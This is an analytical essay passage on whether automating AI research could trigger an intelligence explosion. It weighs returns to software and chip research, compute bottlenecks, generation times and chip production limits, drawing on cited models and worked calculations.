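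The gain per point is probably also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is therefore evidence that the feedback was too weak up to mid-2026, but it is less informative about the next few years.

### From chips to AI, premise by premise

One argument from chip history predicts that automated AI research will slow down:

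1. Each doubling of the transistor count took more research than the one before.
2. AI research gets harder in the same way.
3. Better chips fed back into chip research, but not strongly enough to overcome the growing difficulty.
4. Better AI will therefore not overcome it either.

The first three premises are well supported. AI companies have had to expand their research much faster than chipmakers did. According to Tadepalli, staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Chip research took almost 13 years to grow by that factor.

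AI companies have also bought far more hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold a year. Measured in doublings, higher spending on hardware supplied almost two-fifths of the combined growth. The rest includes software improvements that companies paid for by hiring more researchers. So far, then, AI progress has been bought with rising investment at least as clearly as Moore's law was.

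The pessimistic conclusion still doesn't follow. Chips' feedback was weak because people did the research, and a faster chip did not create more engineers. An AI system that can do an engineer's job effectively adds to the number of engineers. To support the pessimistic conclusion, one has to show that research effort would grow much less than A even when AI systems do the research.

The optimistic argument uses the same history:

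1. Chip research yielded about five doublings for each doubling of effort.
2. With returns that high, researchers who ran on the chips they were improving would have sped up dramatically.
3. AI researchers do run on the software they improve.
4. AI progress will therefore speed up dramatically.

The argument is weakest in its third step, which moves from chips to AI. Returns to AI research appear to be much closer to 1, so even a modest bottleneck could push the process below the threshold. Chips also had an advantage that AI software may lack, because engineers could repeat a single kind of improvement, shrinking the transistor, for decades.

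In 1975, Moore expected chip progress to slow because engineers had nearly run out of clever layouts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar risk for AI. If software already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, AI systems can at most double the software's efficiency. AI systems could therefore make rapid progress on such tasks and then stall, unless they also got better at the parts of research that people still do. Improvements that are quick to check, such as making a model run faster, are most likely to come first.

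### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, states this point as a formal condition. He divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. AI progress can increase the share of tasks that AI systems can do, which he calls capability, or the work they do per unit of computing, which he calls efficiency. An explosion needs both to improve quickly.

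If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, as wafer processing did for chips. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. It can replace its human staff, but its chips limit how many AI researchers it can run.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the return is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

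He measures capability by the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time in METR's tests, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. From the spread of task lengths in the tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That gives a return of 3.45, well above 1.

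Efficiency is therefore the likelier obstacle. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and his model can't describe full automation because it assumes that some tasks always need people. The more useful finding is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. His result agrees with the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, but this is weak confirmation because the two share some data.

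### Could a shortage of computing stop the loop?

Those simulations leave out what may be the biggest obstacle, the limited supply of chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. About 90 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow enormously while the number of chips stayed roughly constant.

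How much this matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Suppose research output is

2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E)

where L is research labour and E is computing for experiments, both set to 1 today. With ten times as much labour and the same computing, output rises only 1.8-fold. Even unlimited labour can no more than double it. If labour can easily replace experiments, however, there is no such ceiling.

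In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing to estimate how easily one can substitute for the other. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible if the computing needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to that of the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

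One reply is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps only if researchers can keep testing models of the same size. If they have to test ever larger ones, the larger models use up the computing saved. A second reply is that researchers can often predict how a large model will perform from small ones, and AI systems might get better at this. AI systems might also use methods that need less computing, or find improvements by reasoning alone.

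The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale, and the rest came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If AI companies with a fixed stock of chips could make only scale-independent progress, efficiency would grow about 9 percent a year, and the return on research would be around 0.1. That assumption is extreme, because companies already have enough chips for very large training runs and could keep improving software at that scale. But it shows why past rates of progress, measured while computing power was growing, may not hold once that growth stops.

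Chipmakers faced a similar limit because they still needed test wafers even when they had good simulations. AI researchers are in a better position because their experiments run on general-purpose hardware and often finish in hours or days. The need for computing power seems likely to reduce the gains from automated research, but there is no good evidence on whether it would reduce them enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

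### How short can each round get?

The equations above treat feedback as continuous, whereas a company has to finish an improvement before it can use it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one round of this feedback the generation time. He proves that progress can become infinitely fast only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. If generation times have a minimum length, growth can keep speeding up as long as the gains in each round get larger, but it never becomes infinite.

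Generation time also matters for forecasts less extreme than infinite growth, which few people expect in practice. At the end of the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate, efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks. The largest training runs now take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run of that length, each model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before to maintain that pace. Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient training could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow progress.

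Ord thinks a plausible path begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI systems shorten each round of research, until the rounds can't get any shorter. After that, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. We couldn't recognise an explosion from a few years of rising growth rates, because a temporary acceleration, like the one in chips in the 1990s, looks the same at first.

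A cycle of improvement also takes much longer for some technologies than for others. Ord puts it at decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, months for improving how companies train a model from scratch, and seconds for changing the software that surrounds a finished model. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI systems better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones advance too.

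## Could automated research speed up chip progress itself?

Automated research could speed up chip progress, and AI systems would have to do only a modest share of the research if it were still as productive as it was before 2014. But its productivity has probably fallen since then, and every improvement has to go through a factory, so better chips would feed back into AI research much more slowly than better software would.

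### Better chips and more chips

AI could increase the supply of computing by helping engineers develop chips that do more calculations per dollar, or by helping companies make more chips of the same kind. Either would let AI companies run more automated researchers, which could then work on increasing the supply further. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999 and 2003, wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law.

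Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgements rather than model outputs, but their order is plausible because chip research had high returns for decades, and building a second copy of a working factory requires hardly any new ideas.

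Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. In a 2004 report, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said a fab took one to two years to build. Today's larger fabs may well take longer.

| Change | Typical delay before it adds to research |
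|---|---|
| Better software for an existing AI model | Almost none |
| A newly trained AI model | Three months or more for the largest training runs |
| A new chip design on an existing process | Design time, plus about three months in the fab |
| A new fab | At least one to two years |
| A new kind of lithography | 18 years from research machine to mass production, for extreme ultraviolet |

A new chip also has to replace old ones before it makes much difference. Suppose AI companies use each chip for five years and buy the same number every year. A new chip that is twice as fast then adds only 20 percent to their total computing in its first year. If they double their purchases every year, the newest chips make up about half of the stock, and the faster chip adds about 50 percent. Better chip technology therefore increases total computing sooner when chip production is growing rapidly.

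### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, built an early model that included both hardware and software. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), he examines how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

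*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee's assessment, describes the model as a simulation of the world economy, AI training, and research on software and hardware. In the model, research in both fields speeds up as AI takes over more cognitive work. The referee thinks the most important input is how much more computing it takes to train the AI at the end of this period than the AI at the start.

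Davidson forecast a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. For hardware, he assumed an average delay of one year across improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. He accepted that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

### When software and hardware research reinforce each other

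*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if technological and economic feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Better software and chips speed up research on both, and higher economic output pays for more research.

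We can write a simplified version of the technological part with the research equation. Let r be the returns to research effort in each field, and let the automated share be the proportion of its research, measured by cost, that AI systems do. If human staff and other inputs stay constant, growth accelerates when

(r for software × automated share) + (r for hardware × automated share) > 1

Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 5 for hardware, and AI systems do all of the software research but only 5 percent of the hardware research. Now double the amount of AI labour:

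1. Software research effort doubles. That is enough for 0.8 extra doublings of software efficiency before progress returns to its old pace, a 1.74-fold gain.
2. Hardware research effort rises by 3.5 percent (2 to the power 0.05). With an r of 5, that is enough for a quarter of a doubling, a 1.19-fold gain.
3. AI companies can therefore run 1.74 × 1.19, or 2.07 times as many AI researchers.

The original doubling has led to more than another doubling, so growth speeds up. Without the hardware gain, it would have led to only a 1.74-fold increase, and each later increase would have been smaller than the one before.

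The economic feedback could triple the hardware term from 0.25 to 0.75, which would raise the total from 1.05 to 1.55. Historically, chips' growing share of the world economy paid for about two-thirds of the extra research that each doubling needed. If that continued, AI would have to supply only the remaining third, so the same AI contribution would support three times as many doublings.

However, people took decades to find the new uses for chips that enlarged the market, and chip sales may bring in less money if progress happens within a few years. In Davidson's 2023 model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stayed fixed.

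Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity (the point at which its equations give infinite growth) within six years. They also find that tasks AI can't do would not prevent a singularity if automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. Chan and colleagues add that we lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much they would slow progress.

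The six years are best read as a sign of how quickly growth could pick up in such a model. Ord showed that progress can't become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, as rounds that go through a fab certainly do.

### What happens if chip research gets harder

In the worked example, the total is just above 1 and depends on an r of 5 for hardware, which comes from transistor counts between 1971 and 2014. AI researchers need more computing per dollar, which depends on wafer costs, chip design and energy use as well as transistor density.

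The r of 5 is based on all research spending, so the automated share must also be measured against the whole budget. If wages are half of that budget, AI systems that replaced every chip engineer would automate only 50 percent of it.

Returns have probably fallen since 2014. By Flamm's figures, the delay to Intel's 10-nanometre node cut the yearly decline in Intel's cost per transistor by more than half. If research effort had kept growing at its old rate, r would have fallen by the same proportion. Intel was an unusually bad case, since TSMC and Samsung overtook it in those years, but an r of 2.5 for hardware seems at least as reasonable as 5.

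In the next table, r for software stays at 0.8, software research is fully automated, and the economic feedback is left out. Growth accelerates where the total is above 1.

| r for hardware | 5% of hardware research automated | 20% automated | 50% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

Halving r, the returns to hardware research, stops the acceleration at 5 percent automation but not at 20 percent. So a little automation of that research can cause acceleration only if past returns continue. With much more automation, progress could keep accelerating even if returns fell a lot.

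r could also keep falling as chips improve. If it starts at 5 and drops by 10 percent with every doubling of hardware performance, the total falls below 1 after three doublings at 5 percent automation, 16 doublings at 20 percent, and 24 at 50 percent. Returns to software research would probably be falling over the same period, which would end the acceleration earlier.

These totals determine whether progress speeds up, but not how soon, since automated engineers would still have to wait for test wafers.

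### How much room is left?

Physical limits leave a lot of room for better chips, including about 13 doublings that silicon's atomic pattern would allow on a flat chip, though nobody knows how to build transistors that small.

Chips also have room to become more energy-efficient. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 700 watts. Davidson's 2023 report uses the same speed as a standard estimate for the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. On those numbers, the brain is 35 times as efficient, or about five doublings ahead. The comparison is very rough, and Davidson questions how far it makes sense to measure a brain in calculations per second.

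Erasing one bit of information also takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If a calculation erases 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. That would leave room for nearly 18 doublings of energy efficiency.

The optimistic case is that engineers have several ways to use this room:

- New kinds of transistor might switch at a lower voltage without leaking more. Halving the voltage cuts the energy for each switch by three-quarters, which is worth two doublings of efficiency.
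- Stacking a thousand layers of transistors would be worth ten doublings of the number per square millimetre.
- Specialised chips can avoid much of the time and energy that ordinary processors spend moving data to and from memory. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* lists several designs, including chips from Groq and Cerebras that hold data in fast memory on the processor itself. Nvidia has also split some AI work between two groups of processors, one for the steps limited by memory and the other for the steps limited by calculation.

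Automated research might help most with ideas like these, since there are many possible materials and designs to search through.

A new kind of transistor has to work in billions of copies on every chip, and getting from a working demonstration to mass production can take a long time, as it did for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Stacking layers of circuitry works well for flash memory because most of the cells are idle at any moment. But if two layers of a busy processor each use as much power as one did before, the same area has to get rid of twice the heat. Stacking also saves less money than shrinking transistors, because a manufacturer usually has to process every extra layer.

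Gains from specialisation are large but hard to repeat. On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking. At 0.021 square micrometres per bit, a gigabyte takes up about 170 square millimetres. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would fill roughly a hundred of the largest chips a standard lithography machine can print, with no space left for calculation. Storing numbers in fewer bits also has a limit, because engineers who have gone from 16 bits to four can halve the length only twice more.

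In 1975, when clever layouts were running out, the industry still had decades of transistor shrinking ahead. Today's options may together yield many doublings, but none looks as repeatable as shrinking was, so it seems risky to assume that r will return to 5.

### Building more chips

Chip production doesn't depend on finding better transistors, so falling returns to research matter less. The number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. It describes a case in which a chip costs about $2 an hour to run but does work worth $20 or even $200. With profits like that, companies would invest trillions of dollars in making more chips.

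Those returns would shrink as the number of AI workers grew, because each additional worker would have less valuable work to do. Davidson pointed out in 2023 that heavy demand could push the price of AI chips back up, and that the supply of chips would then limit how many AI systems companies could run.

Chip supply can't respond quickly to demand. The National Academies noted that the newest products usually come from the newest fabs, which run at full capacity, and that demand may already be fading when a new fab opens. So far, AI companies have taken over capacity that once served other customers. If AI chips used a tenth of all leading-edge wafers, three doublings would raise their share to four-fifths. After that, the number of AI chips could grow only about as fast as fab capacity, unless each wafer yielded more chips.

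Money and electricity could also run short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger projects will take longer, which would slow AI progress. It reports that the hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, cost nearly $10 billion. A thousand times as much computing would cost at least $10 trillion at the same prices, and investors are unlikely to risk that much while the returns are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing.

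AI could loosen some of these limits by earning money, planning construction or controlling robots. But a new fab also needs machines from companies such as ASML, which would have to enlarge their own factories first. If a fab takes two years to build, the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation leave time for three successive rounds of construction. To raise chip production a thousandfold in that time, each round would have to increase capacity tenfold.
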